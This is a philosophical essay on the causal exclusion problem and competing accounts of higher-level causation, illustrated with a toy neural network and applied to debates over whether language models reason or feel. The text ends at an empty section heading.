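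Cox expects Yablo's defenders to loosen the definition, and argues that a looser relation would no longer be a rival to existing theories of mind and body. The French feature shows why someone might accept that result. If a ball's being red and round doesn't compete with its being red as a cause of Sophie's pecking, then (3,1) needn't compete with the French feature, even though (3,1) isn't a determinate of that feature. Two properties seem able to avoid excluding each other even when neither is a determinate of the other.

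That affects how much Yablo has to prove. Menzies (2006), in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, credits him with the claim that the relation between mental and neural properties is "analogous to, if not identical with" determination. An analogy is enough only if mental and neural properties share whatever stops red and scarlet from competing. One candidate is that nothing can have the determinate without the determinable, which Bennett's test for overdetermination picks out. If the triangle had been red without being scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, and it could not have been scarlet without being red. Red and scarlet therefore give the same answers as *the first pair differs* and (1,0), but we could have reached that result from Bennett's test without mentioning colours.

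Menzies thinks Yablo's observations lack the force Yablo claimed but point to a better answer. On this answer, causation is contrastive, so we should ask what made one thing happen rather than another. In *The Exclusion Problem, the Determination Relation, and Contrastive Causation*, he argues that, on such an account, the exclusion principle is false for sufficient causes but not for difference-makers.

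### Shoemaker's subset account

Sydney Shoemaker offered a different explanation of why determinables and determinates don't compete, and Wilson had developed a similar one slightly earlier. On the *subset account*, each determinate has all the causal powers of its determinable and at least one more. Red things can make Sophie peck. Scarlet things can also make her cousin Alice peck, because Alice pecks only at scarlet. Shoemaker says we can think of the redness as part of the scarlet. We don't usually suppose that a whole and its part are redundant causes of the same effect.

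To apply this to the small network, we can imagine adding two units, one that receives only h1 and one that receives only h2.

| Power | (1,0) | (0,1) | *The first pair differs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| To produce a "no" if the second pair matches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To activate the added unit that receives h1 | Yes | No | No |
| To activate the added unit that receives h2 | No | Yes | No |

The added units are necessary because (1,0) and (0,1) have the same effects in the network as it stands. If we counted only those effects, each realizer would have the same powers as *the first pair differs*, and the subset would not be proper. Shoemaker's account works here because a state's powers include what it would do in other circumstances, even ones that never arise. The extra powers are easier to find in a large model, where different parts already respond to different combinations of units.

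The main doubt about the account is whether a determinable adds anything. Every power that red gives the triangle is one that scarlet already gives it. Gillett and Rives object that positing both properties counts the same powers twice. Wilson answers that each power of the determinable is identical with a power of the determinate, so nothing is counted twice. A similar answer did not persuade Rives in a 2006 exchange on a philosophy blog, *Do Determinables Exist? (2)*. He allows that things have the powers that define the determinable, but he doesn't see how that answers the argument from simplicity, which is that if scarlet supplies the powers, we don't need a second property to supply them.

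Wilson can say that the smaller set of powers marks a real similarity. The power to produce a "no" when the second pair matches is what (1,0) and (0,1) share. Someone who lists only the two hidden states has to mention that power to explain why the states belong together. This gives us a reason to pick out the set, though Rives could still deny that the set is a further property.

Philosophers also disagree about whether both properties cause the effect. Schroer, in *Can determinable properties earn their keep?*, points out that critics assume that a property with the power to cause something does cause it whenever the conditions are right. Redness and scarlet would then both cause the peck, giving it two causes again. Shoemaker rejects the assumption. He says that a cause must also be proportional to its effect, so redness caused the peck but scarlet, which brings too many irrelevant powers,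 did not. Schroer thinks that the critics simply assume their principle, while Shoemaker offers little support for his beyond examples like Sophie. Schroer argues that both sides need a theory of causation to settle the matter. Brian McLaughlin suspects that proportionality is only a rule for giving good explanations.

Shoemaker's answer also undermines the claim Yablo began with. If only one of the two properties can be the cause, then red and scarlet do compete, and red is the cause. In *Disproportional mental causation*, Tiehen (2011) reads Yablo himself as making mental states compete with their realizers, and argues that any such view faces counterexamples. Harbecke suggests a milder reading, on which a mental state and its realizer both have causal influence but only one counts as *the* cause. On the stricter reading, *the first pair differs* caused the small network's "no". The hidden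 values (1,0) did not cause it, even though they were enough to produce it together with the weights and the other hidden values. The higher-level explanation would then be preserved only by denying that the numerical one identifies the cause.

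## Proportional causes and interventions

Shoemaker's view that redness made Sophie peck, and scarlet did not, depends on the idea that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. Sophie pecks at every shade of red, so "the triangle was scarlet" is too specific. She ignores blue things, so "the triangle was coloured" is too general.

Yablo made the idea exact in 1997 with a definition that *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* adapts. A general property *screens off* a more specific one if the effect would still have occurred with the general property present and the specific one absent. Red screens off scarlet because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, but coloured does not screen off red because she would not have pecked at a blue one. A proportional cause screens off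 every more specific property, and no more general property screens it off. In the small network, *the first pair differs* screens off the hidden values (1,0) because (0,1) would have produced the same "no".

Philosophers disagree about what proportionality tests. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* distinguishes three views, on which proportionality bears on whether a causal claim is true, how well it explains, or whether it is sensible to assert in conversation. Proportionality could show that a realizer is not a cause only if the first view is right.

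### When a realizer makes no difference

Christian List and Peter Menzies used a test of truth against Kim in 2009. As Jäger explains in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021), they hold that C makes a difference to E if it meets two conditions:

- *Presence*: if C were present, E would be present.
- *Absence*: if C were absent, E would be absent.

A conditional of this kind is true if, of the situations where its first half is true, the closest to the actual situation are all ones where its second half is true too. On David Lewis's standard account, no other situation is as close to the actual one as it is to itself, so the presence condition would be true of any C and E that both occurred. List and Menzies want the condition to be harder to meet, so they allow other situations to tie with the actual one for closeness.

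Suppose someone waves for a taxi. Her intention to do so meets both the presence and absence conditions. The vaguer intention to wave may fail the presence condition, because in an equally close situation she might have intended to wave at a friend. Her exact neural state fails the absence condition, because without it she would have been in a slightly different neural state that realized the same intention, and she would still have waved for the taxi.

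Suppose M makes a difference to E, and P realizes M. P guarantees M, so P meets the presence condition if M does, and only the absence condition is in doubt. If M would have disappeared along with P, then E would have disappeared too, so both M and P make a difference. Both also make a difference if M would have remained with a new realizer but E would not have occurred. But if M might have remained with a new realizer, and E would have occurred anyway, P fails the absence condition and only M makes a difference. List and Menzies call this *downward exclusion*.

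Either way, M is a cause, which Kim denied. Downward exclusion seems to conflict with causal closure, because the physical state P no longer counts as a cause. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, reports Weslake's answer that P is still sufficient for E, which may be all that closure requires. But a follower of Kim can then restate the exclusion principle in terms of sufficiency. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that P would then make M irrelevant by being sufficient for E, whether or not P makes a difference to E. List and Menzies need a separate reason to reject this version of the principle.

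In the small network, the input (1,0,1,1) sets the hidden pair h1 and h2 to (1,0). The table shows what happens if we change that pair and leave the second pair matching.

| h1, h2 | First pair | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | Differs | 0.01 | "No" |
| (0,1) | Differs | 0.01 | "No" |
| (0,0) | Matches | 0 | "Yes" |

The higher-level property *the first pair differs* meets both conditions. If we would have had (0,1) without (1,0), the answer would still have been "no", so (1,0) fails the absence condition and the higher-level property excludes it.

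### Which alternative is nearest

It isn't obvious that without (1,0) we would have had (0,1). Getting from (1,0) to (0,1) requires changing both hidden values and both inputs, while getting to (0,0) requires changing only one of each. If we measure closeness by counting changes, then without (1,0) the pair would have matched and the answer would have been "yes", so (1,0) does make a difference.

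Other measures give other results. If the inputs could be fractions, (0.99,0) would be closer to (1,0) than (0,0) is. It gives a Y of 0.0099, which is still a "no", so (1,0) would again make no difference to the answer, though it would make a difference to whether Y is exactly 0.01. The network's arithmetic doesn't determine which measure to use or which effect to ask about.

Jäger makes the same objection with Sophie. Scientists draw a disk at random from a box containing one crimson disk and one blue disk. They draw the crimson one, and she pecks. Had the disk not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. So on List and Menzies's account, the disk's being crimson made a difference, even though the exact shade mattered no more to Sophie than before.

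He also objects that List and Menzies don't explain how many situations tie for closest. The input (1,0,1,0) is only one digit away from the actual input, (1,0,1,1). The first pair differs in both, but the network answers "yes" to (1,0,1,0). If that input ties with the actual one, *the first pair differs* fails the presence condition and isn't a difference-maker. If only inputs with a matching second pair can tie, it meets the condition.

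Jäger doubts that ordinary speech allows such ties. Suppose Anna bets Beth that if she flicked the switch, the light would come on. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth has to pay, even though the bulb was loose and the light might easily have stayed off.

Jäger would return to a version of Yablo's test that covers only cases where the pair's two values differ but aren't (1,0). The answer in those cases is "no", so (1,0) isn't proportional, whatever the nearest alternative is. But he then has to rule out artificial disjunctions such as *red or with a worm attached*, which screens off red because Sophie also pecks at worms. He does this by excluding disjunctions that are much less natural than their parts.

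That isn't always easy to judge. In the network, *the two pairs disagree* screens off *the first pair differs and the second matches*, because the answer is also "no" when the first pair matches and the second differs. We could describe this broader property as an artificial list of two cases or as the relation that the task is about.

On Jäger's account, a property and its realizer can never both be proportional causes of one effect. He therefore keeps an exclusion principle for difference-makers but gives up the claim that every physical effect with a cause has a microphysical difference-maker.

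### Hemlock, rocks and barking dogs

McDonnell argues that proportionality is too strict a test for causation, because ordinary causes are hardly ever proportional. We say that Socrates died because he drank hemlock, a window broke because Suzy threw a rock, and a baby woke because a dog barked. But another poison, a brick, or a slamming door would have had the same effects, so if causation requires proportionality, all three claims are false. The requirement would also make it harder to hold people responsible. If a sandcastle collapsed because some heavy object hit it, and not because Lucy dropped a rock, it is hard to blame Lucy.

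List and Menzies could reply that Socrates had no other poison within reach, so he would have lived without the hemlock. McDonnell answers that the usual story about Sophie leaves open whether another red object was within reach, and List and Menzies need one to exclude scarlet as a cause.

Backup causes are a worse problem for proportionality. Suppose Suzy picks up the only rock and breaks a window with it. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window, but it fails the absence condition, because the window would have broken without it. The less specific cause, *a child threw the rock*, passes, because the window wouldn't have broken if neither child had thrown it. Similarly, an attention head may have a backup that would copy a name if the first head didn't. A strict rule of proportionality would then imply that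 the head that actually copied the name didn't cause the model to output it.

Lewis counted Suzy's throw as a cause of the window's breaking by tracing a chain of causes. Her throw caused the rock to pass a certain point in the air, and its passing that point caused the window to break, since by then Billy had lost his chance to break it. List and Menzies can't easily use this solution. Each link may be proportional, but Suzy's throw is still too specific for the broken window, so they would have to accept that a chain of proportional links can connect a cause to an effect it isn't proportional to.

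McDonnell concludes that proportionality usually makes an explanation better but doesn't decide which causal claims are true. If so, proportionality doesn't answer Kim, whose argument is about causes. The small network supports McDonnell. If a researcher sets h1 to 0 on the input (1,0,1,1), the output changes from "no" to "yes". This is about the strongest evidence there could be that h1's being 1 was a cause of the "no", and the fact that h2 could have produced the same output isn't a good enough reason to deny it.

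### Changing a property but not its realizer

James Woodward's *interventionist* theory of 2003 doesn't require causes to be proportional. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, perhaps with other variables held fixed. On this view, the hidden values (1,0) cause the "no" because changing them to (0,0) would change the answer, even though changing them to (0,1) would not. Nobody has to decide which alternative is closer. *The first pair differs* seems to count as a cause too, since changing it also changes the answer.

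The difficulty lies in what counts as an intervention. As Weslake (2024) sets out in *Exclusion Excluded*, an intervention on X with respect to Y has to meet four conditions:

- It is a cause of X.
- At least one of its settings is enough to fix the value of X.
- It affects Y only by way of X.
- It is statistically independent of any cause of Y that works by another route.

A well-run drug trial comes close to an ideal intervention. A coin toss decides who gets the drug, affects recovery only through the drug, and has nothing to do with how old or ill the patients are.

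Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 and 2010 that nobody can intervene on a higher-level property in this sense. Whatever changes M also changes its realizer, and the realizer affects Y by a route that doesn't go through M. So the supposed intervention fails both of the last two conditions, and M causes nothing. In the network, a researcher can't turn a mismatch into a match while keeping h1 at 1 and h2 at 0. The argument doesn't require causal closure. It applies to any two properties where one guarantees the other, so scarlet would have the effects we attribute to redness, and redness would have none.

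Woodward replied in 2015 that he had meant his definition of an intervention only for models whose variables are suitably independent. For models that include both a property and its realizer, he amended the definition to exempt the realizer. Changing a property M can then still count as an intervention on M even if it also changes M's realizer, P.

Weslake reaches a similar result by keeping M and P in separate models. He requires that researchers could, in principle, set a model's variables to every combination of their values. Nobody can combine the hidden values (1,0) with *the first pair matches*, so the two variables can't share a model. He then applies the last two conditions only within models that contain the intervention, X and Y. No such model contains both M and P, so P's route to Y doesn't count against M. One accurate model is enough to make a causal claim true, so M and P can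 both be causes.

Weslake argues that this exception is principled. The last two conditions are meant to rule out confounders, and something can only be a confounder if it could have varied separately. Nobody who tests whether heating a sealed gas raises its pressure tries to hold the motion of the molecules fixed. And if we had to control for everything that guarantees a cause, nothing would count as a cause, because for any variable we can define another that guarantees it.

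The amendment also treats dualists differently from nonreductive physicalists. A dualist thinks the mental property could change while everything physical stays the same, so mental and physical properties can appear in one model. If closure is true, changing the mental property in that model has no effect. The exclusion problem is therefore real for dualists, which is also the result of Bennett's test.

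I don't think Kim would accept that this settles the matter. Every intervention that shows M making a difference also changes P, so we would see the same results if P alone caused the effect. Weslake can answer that this objection assumes M and P compete to be the cause, which the theory gives us no reason to expect. He doesn't claim that his arguments are decisive, but they show that one well-developed theory of causation, with a motivated definition of an intervention, allows both M and P to be causes.

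### Meaning and the pocket calculator

Weslake raises a problem for interventionists about properties that depend on a system's surroundings. The meaning of a belief may depend partly on the brain and partly on what the believer has encountered in the world. If we vary the world and hold the brain state fixed, the meaning changes but the behaviour doesn't. Both can change if we instead vary the brain state and hold the world fixed. Interventionism requires only one suitable model in which changing the meaning changes the behaviour, so the meaning counts as a cause of the behaviour.

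But we can do the same with a pocket calculator, an example Weslake takes from Michael Rescorla. What the calculator's states mean depends on its physical condition and on how people interpret it. If we fix the interpretation and vary the physical condition, the meaning and the output both change. By the same reasoning, then, the meaning would cause the output, but Weslake and Rescorla both think it doesn't.

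We can't reject every case with this structure, because some involve genuine causation. For example, air causes a struck match to light. The match still lights if we keep the oxygen and vary the other gases, but not if we remove the oxygen and keep the other gases. Weslake concludes that interventionists still have to explain why minds are like the match case and not like the calculator case.

The small network has the calculator's structure. If we keep the faces and set h3 to 1 by hand, we change both the answer and what the hidden units represent. If we swap the faces for arrows, we change only what the units represent. So experiments that change a feature's activity can show that the activity matters to the output, but they don't show that what the feature represents matters, unless someone can say how such a network differs from a calculator.

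### Variables with determinate effects

Proportionality may be more useful as a guide to choosing variables than as a test of which causes are real. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues reached a similar idea in machine learning with a framework called *causal feature learning*. One of their problems was to find which aspect of an image, such as a red traffic light, makes a self-driving car stop when the data are only pixel values.

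Their rule puts two detailed states in the same group exactly when setting one would give each outcome the same probability as setting the other. Each group becomes one value of a new variable. Suppose we describe Sophie's targets by hue, from 0 to 360 degrees. She pecks at all the red hues and none of the others, so the rule gives two groups, red and not red. Red has a *determinate effect*, meaning that an experimenter can show her any shade of red and get the same result.

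*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* shows that this amounts to a probabilistic version of Yablo's test. Among variables that have a determinate effect at each of their values, we should prefer the coarsest.

The right level of detail depends on which effect we want to explain. In the small network, as long as the second pair matches, Y is one hundredth of the sum h1 + h2. To explain the exact value of Y, we need a separate group for each sum. To explain only the answer, we need two groups, one for sums above 0 and one for a sum of 0. On ordinary runs, the sum is above 0 when the first pair differs and 0 when it matches.

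This also explains why List and Menzies had trouble with the nearest alternative. "Not (1,0)" covers both (0,1), which gives a "no", and (0,0), which gives a "yes", so it has no determinate effect. "Not scarlet" has the same problem. We can avoid asking what would have happened without (1,0) by specifying which values to compare.

If we compare (1,0) with (0,0), the hidden values do make a determinate difference to the answer. The higher-level claim implies this one. Suppose red as opposed to not red makes a determinate difference to whether Sophie pecks. Scarlet is a way of being red and cyan is a way of not being red, so scarlet as opposed to cyan must make the same difference. The reverse doesn't follow, since a pigeon that pecked only at scarlet would also distinguish it from cyan. The article prefers the higher-level claim because it is more informative. This also answers Laura Franklin-Hall's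 question of why we should choose *red or not red* over *scarlet or cyan* when both predict the pecking. On this account, a higher-level cause comes with lower-level ones rather than excluding them.

The preference for coarse variables needs some limit. Franklin-Hall points out that if Sophie also pecked when someone tickled her, *red or tickled* would be coarser still. The article replies that the choice depends on which possibilities an experiment includes, and that *red or tickled* is the better variable if it includes tickling. But if we apply this rule to every possible state of a neural network's layer and take the final answer as the effect, it sorts the states by the answer they lead to. We would then explain a "no" by citing a state of the kind that leads to "no", which is as uninformative as saying that a pill causes sleep because it has some property that causes sleep.

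Woodward now thinks that proportionality allows coarse variables but doesn't require them. An exact physical description would satisfy it even better, but he points out that nobody has one. That reason for using coarse variables doesn't apply to neural networks, because researchers can record every weight and activation. If they prefer to describe networks in terms of features or algorithms, they must have another reason, such as that those descriptions cover more cases or are easier to understand.

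### When the effect is a probability

Internal states are harder to group by their effects when those effects are probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and two different states of a layer will rarely produce exactly the same probabilities. If we wanted to explain all these probabilities, almost every state would need its own group. We can get useful groups only by choosing some feature of the probabilities to explain, such as how likely the model is to refuse a request.

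*Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (Zhang, 2026) gives an account of explanations like this. An outcome depends on a higher-level condition, in Zhang's minimal sense, if changing the condition would change the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The condition explains something only if changing it would also change the feature of the probabilities we are asking about, across the relevant range of background conditions.

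According to Zhang, a lower-level account makes such an explanation redundant only if it reproduces the same contrast, in the same feature and at the same level of detail, over the same range of conditions. It must also have support that doesn't come from the results it is meant to explain.

Zhang illustrates this with an imaginary experiment in which people choose between two answers while doing another task. They make more slow errors when the other task is demanding. In a simple neural model, a signal either gets through and produces a fast, correct response, or fails and produces a slow guess that is wrong half the time.

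| Choice | Other task | Signal gets through | Slow errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Undemanding | 80% | 10% |
| Easy | Demanding | 60% | 20% |
| Hard | Undemanding | 60% | 20% |
| Hard | Demanding | 40% | 30% |

If there is independent evidence for these signal rates, the neural model explains the rise in slow errors for both easy and hard choices. Zhang accepts that the model can replace the psychological explanation without losing anything.

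A second neural model has the same overall rates of errors and fast responses, but in this one people make their errors when they respond fast and correct them when they respond slowly. For easy choices with an undemanding task, it predicts 70% fast correct responses, 10% fast errors and 20% slow correct responses. The overall rates are right, but the model predicts no slow errors, so it can't explain why they become more common.

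Zhang's test leaves open whether the higher-level condition has any causal power of its own, and it allows some higher-level explanations to be replaced. In a deterministic network, the limiting case, every probability is 0 or 1. A record of the activations on (1,0,1,1) can't replace the explanation that the first pair differs, because it doesn't show what would happen on other inputs. The 36 weights determine what would happen on every input, but someone still has to work out from them what a mismatch does. A rule about whether h1 + h2 is above 0 contains no higher-level words and gives the same contrast directly, so by this test it could replace the explanation without loss.

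## Explanations that answer different questions

Suppose Kim is right that the hidden values (1,0) caused the small network's "no" and that *the first pair differs* caused nothing. The higher-level explanation might still be a good one, because it shows that (0,1) would have led to the same answer. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave this kind of reply to the exclusion problem in 1990. They grant that only the realizer causes the effect, but they think the higher-level property still explains it. Other philosophers argue that the two explanations explain different things. If either reply works, it also affects the common argument that language models can't reason or understand because they are "just" multiplying matrices or predicting the next word.

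### Properties that ensure a cause

A closed flask of boiling water cracks. The crack began when one particular molecule hit the glass hard enough to break a bond, but it is more helpful to say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling. At that temperature, some molecule was almost certain to break a bond. Jackson and Pettit call explaining the crack by the boiling a *program explanation* because they compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures that a machine goes through suitable electrical states, while those states physically produce the result.

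Minds are more like another of Pettit's examples, an eraser that bends because it is elastic. The realizer of the elasticity is the molecular structure of the rubber. That structure produces the bending, and the elasticity ensures that the eraser has some structure that would. As *Beyond Program Explanation* (2007) sets out Pettit's view, a higher-level property programs for an effect if it meets three conditions:

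- It can't be present without some lower-level property or other, and it doesn't cause that lower-level property.
- All or most of the lower-level properties that could accompany it would generally produce an effect of that kind in the circumstances.
- The one that actually accompanies it did produce the effect.

On the input (1,0,1,1), *the first pair differs* meets all three conditions. The first pair can differ only by being (1,0) or (0,1). Either would produce a "no" when the second pair matches, and on this input (1,0) did.

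But the word "most" makes these conditions too easy to meet. With inputs of 0 and 1, h1 and h2 can take only three combinations of values, and two of the three lead to a "no" when the second pair matches. So the property of having *some values or other* would also meet the conditions. In a deterministic network, Pettit could require every realizer to produce the effect. But the property of *being in a state that leads to "no"* would still qualify, and it explains the "no" as little as a pill's power to cause sleep explains why the pill causes sleep. A program explanation can therefore be true by these conditions without being worth giving.

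Kim objected in 1998 that this account leaves the higher-level property causally idle. The property may carry information about the real cause, but so can things that have no influence on the effect. A doctor can infer from a child's spots that the measles virus is present, but the virus, not the spots, causes the fever.

Jackson and Pettit answer that a program explanation gives information that the detailed one lacks. Someone who knew only which molecule broke the bond wouldn't know that the flask would probably have cracked even without that molecule. Programming properties also differ from spots. A doctor could cover or remove the spots and the fever would continue, but any change that turns the first pair's mismatch into a match must also change the hidden values from (1,0).

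Kim could accept both points, since neither implies that the mismatch causes anything, and Jackson and Pettit don't claim that it does. *Beyond Program Explanation* objects that they have conceded what they were supposed to defend. A woman who waves to a friend thinks her wish raised her arm, but on Pettit's view it only ensured that something else would. How much this matters depends on what the dispute is about. *How to be Psychologically Relevant* notes that recent writers seem to use "causal relevance" to mean relevance to a causal explanation. The charge against mental properties is then that they are redundant in explanations, and Pettit has an answer to that. He can also satisfy Kim's explanatory realism, because he means "ensuring" to be a relation that holds whatever anyone knows about it.

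*Beyond Program Explanation* points out that when a computer runs a program, the program seems to cause the electrical states in the ordinary way. If a wish and its realizer are two separate occurrences, "the wish ensures the realizer" is naturally read as causal too, and overdetermination becomes a worry again. The ensuring relation is easy to understand in the small network, because two numbers can't be unequal without having particular unequal values, just as nobody can own a pet without owning a particular kind of animal. For a pain, Pettit needs a further account of why it can't be present without a realizer, and the constitution and determinable-determinate replies are attempts to provide one.

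In a program explanation, the content of a feature can be relevant to the output. Suppose h3 and h4 represent whether two faces have the same expression. Given what the inputs stand for, the units can't represent a match without having equal values, and equal values lead to a "no" if the first pair differs. So the fact that the units represented a match programs for the "no". The meaning of a pocket calculator's states is relevant in the same way, since a state can't mean "four" to the calculator's users without being one of the states that make the screen show a 4. This is compatible with Weslake's view that the meaning of those states causes nothing, because program explanation doesn't require the meaning to be a cause. But a feature's content can then be relevant in Pettit's sense even if it matters no more in a network than meaning does in a calculator.

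### Why the arm rose, and why the muscles contracted as they did

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one, and also because nerve signals made the muscles in her arms contract. According to the *dual explanandum strategy*, these two explanations answer different questions. (An *explanandum* is whatever an explanation explains.) In the case of the woman who waves, her wish explains why her arm rose at all, and the activity of her neurons explains why her muscles contracted with exactly that force and timing. Kim's principle rules out two complete and independent explanations of one event, so it doesn't apply if each explanation has its own explanandum.

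Karsten Stueber defends a version of the dual explanandum strategy in *Mental causation and the paradoxes of explanation* (2005). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, causal relations can't be separated from the explanatory schemes that express them. Psychology and neuroscience explain different things, so they track different causal relations, which don't compete. Lynne Rudder Baker and Tyler Burge had answered Kim more simply, by pointing to the success of psychological explanations. Kim and Louise Antony replied that this success is the puzzle, because it is unclear how such explanations can work so well if mental properties have no effects. Stueber thinks appealing to this success can answer Kim only as part of the dual explanandum strategy.

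But the rising of an arm is also a physical event, so causal closure applies to it as much as to the muscle contractions. Once the muscles had contracted exactly as they did, the arm was bound to rise, so a full explanation of the contractions seems to explain the rising too.

The small network has the same problem. On the input (1,0,1,1), the fact that the first pair differs helps explain why the answer was "no", but not why Y was exactly 0.01. The numbers explain both, since anyone who knows that Y was 0.01 and how to read it knows that the answer was "no". The higher-level explanation avoids exclusion only if a good explanation of the answer should omit details that made no difference to it. So the strategy depends on something like proportionality and isn't enough on its own.

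Fred Dretske divided the questions differently, into those about *triggering causes* and those about *structuring causes*. When a room gets cold and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the cold is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever set up the thermostat to respond this way, such as someone wiring it to the furnace. Dretske thought that neuroscience finds the triggering causes of behaviour and psychology finds the structuring causes. For example, when an animal learns, a brain state gains control over a movement because of what that state indicates about the world.

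This gives content a more substantial role than program explanation does. When developers train a network to compare faces, training strengthens the connections from states that track matching expressions, because tracking them reduces errors. If someone later swaps the faces for arrows, the activations stay the same, but the faces still help explain why the network has those weights. The small, hand-made network was not trained, so its weights can't be explained this way.

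Kim replied that closure is false if any behaviour has an irreducibly mental cause, and that if every structuring cause is also physical, the exclusion problem applies to structuring causes too. The problem also applies to training, which is itself a long calculation. The starting weights, the examples and the update rules are enough to determine the final weights, and the examples enter the calculation only as numbers.

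Neil Campbell goes further than Stueber or Dretske. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, he distinguishes the two explanations by what they explain, what they cite, and whether they are causal. An explanation that gives someone's reasons need not be causal, so it need not compete with the other explanation over what caused the action. But Donald Davidson had pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for an action and do it, but not for that reason. The woman might have wished to greet her friend and also wanted a taxi, and waved only for the taxi. Davidson thought that only causation could make one of these the reason she waved. Researchers have the same concern about language models, because two features may both be active and make sense of an output when only one of them affected it.

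### "Just" matrices and next words

Two explanations *compete* if accepting one requires rejecting the other. We can test for this by supposing that the first is completely true and asking whether the second could also be true. Explanations can use different words, cite causes of different sizes and answer different questions without competing.

People often treat a low-level description of a language model as if it competed with any mental one. They say, for example, that the model is just multiplying matrices or just predicting the next token. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the small network multiplies its inputs by a matrix to get the totals for h1 to h4. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token by showing it vast amounts of text and adjusting the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next.

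Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that a description of this kind makes a mental explanation superfluous only if it meets two conditions:

- *Competition*: accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the mental one.
- *Better explanation*: the debunking explanation is the better of the two, for example because it posits less.

They don't claim that no argument can meet both conditions, only that it is harder than people realize.

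The first condition often fails. Most people accept that a human action can have both a psychological and a neurological explanation, and these don't obviously compete. So the debunker must either accept that the same reasoning would debunk human minds or explain why the explanations compete in a language model but not in a person.

In a footnote, Grzankowski and colleagues concede that causal closure gives a good reason to think the explanations compete in people too, because closure favours the neurological explanation unless our actions are overdetermined. They weigh this against the consequences of denying that wants and beliefs cause anything, quoting Jerry Fodor, who wrote that if his wanting wasn't literally responsible for his reaching, "it's the end of the world". They add that many philosophers would rather accept overdetermination.

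The footnote leaves out other ways to keep both explanations, such as Pereboom's and Weslake's. Even so, Kim's argument is little use to someone who wants to debunk only language models, because nothing in it is specific to computers. Anyone who uses it to deny that a model's beliefs cause its answers has to say the same about people, or identify beliefs with lower-level states in both.

Another problem with the next-token description is that it is extremely general. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. A model that learned to do either by reasoning would still be predicting the next token. This doesn't show that any model did learn to reason, but the training doesn't rule it out.

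Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term *redescription fallacy* for the inference that because developers train language models to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all the models do, and so they can't have abilities such as reasoning. Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in this. It ignores later training, in which developers adjust the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. A sceptic can correct the first mistake by adding the later training to the description. The second is more serious. For example, knowing that natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring doesn't explain how an eye works.

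Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that redescribing a model as matrix multiplication can't settle a dispute about how its causes are organized. Even a complete mathematical description wouldn't, on its own, explain what the model does in a particular context.

A second small network could store the right answers to all sixteen inputs and retrieve them without comparing anything. It too would multiply matrices, so we can't tell from "it multiplied matrices" whether a network compared the pairs or retrieved an answer. Those two explanations of a "no" do compete, because a network that got the answer by retrieving it didn't get it by comparing the pairs. They also lead us to expect different behavior on (2,0,1,0), for which the second network has no stored answer.

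In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) finds a similar ambiguity in a well-known description by Emily Bender and colleagues, who wrote that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences from its training text. This could mean that the model combines tokens according to how they are distributed in text, which describes the task but not how the model does it. It could also mean that the model draws its output from a stored table of sequences. That is a claim about the algorithm, and it competes with the claim that the model uses internal representations of what the text is about.

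The second reading can be false. Yetman cites a study in which Li and colleagues trained a model on millions of records of the board game Othello that listed only the moves. At its best, 99.99% of the moves it chose were legal. They then trained the model again on records that left out a quarter of the possible games, and tested it on games from the full range. It chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, which would be hard to explain if it only looked up stored sequences.

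### Reports of experience

Grzankowski and colleagues think explanations do compete in at least one kind of case. People write a great deal about what they feel, and developers train language models on that writing. This plausibly fully explains how a model can produce a report of pain, and it competes with the explanation that the model felt pain.

By that definition, the two explanations compete only over what causes the words. A parrot may have learned to say "I'm hungry" by copying its owner and still be hungry. But once we know how it learned the words, we have to reject the claim that it says them because it is hungry, so its saying them is no longer evidence of hunger. In the same way, a model could have learned from human writing to report pain and also feel pain. If the training alone accounts for the report, the pain doesn't explain it, and the report gives us no reason to believe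 the model is in pain.

Kim's functional reduction suggests why training on worked problems doesn't count against reasoning in the same way. If reasoning is whatever process plays a certain role in getting from premises to conclusions, then a model that learns to carry out such a process has learned to reason, and it does so through matrix multiplications. This explanation doesn't work for felt pain if, as Kim thought, no role defines it. Grzankowski and colleagues draw a similar line between states such as belief, which have undemanding definitions, and conscious experience. A philosopher who thinks pain is also defined entirely by its role would see less competition here than they do.

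| Explanation of a model's output | Explanation it is meant to replace | Do they compete? |
|---|---|---|
| It multiplied matrices | It reasoned | No |
| Developers trained it to predict the next token | It reasoned | No |
| It retrieved a stored answer | It reasoned its way to that answer | Yes |
| It learned to report pain from people's writing | It reported pain because it felt pain | Yes, if the training is the whole explanation |

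When two explanations do compete, the debunker has to show that theirs is better. The debunker's explanation usually posits less, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that simplicity decides the matter only if the explanations are otherwise equal. They use the example of the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look, one has to keep track of her false belief that the marble is still in the basket. If a model passes because it can track what people believe, it should also do well on other tasks that require this. "It predicted the next token" fits any result, so it gives no basis for predicting how the model will do on those tasks.

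One could object that the debunking explanation predicts failure when someone changes the details of the story. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. Next-token prediction is compatible with both superficial matching and a real ability to track beliefs.

### What compatibility leaves open

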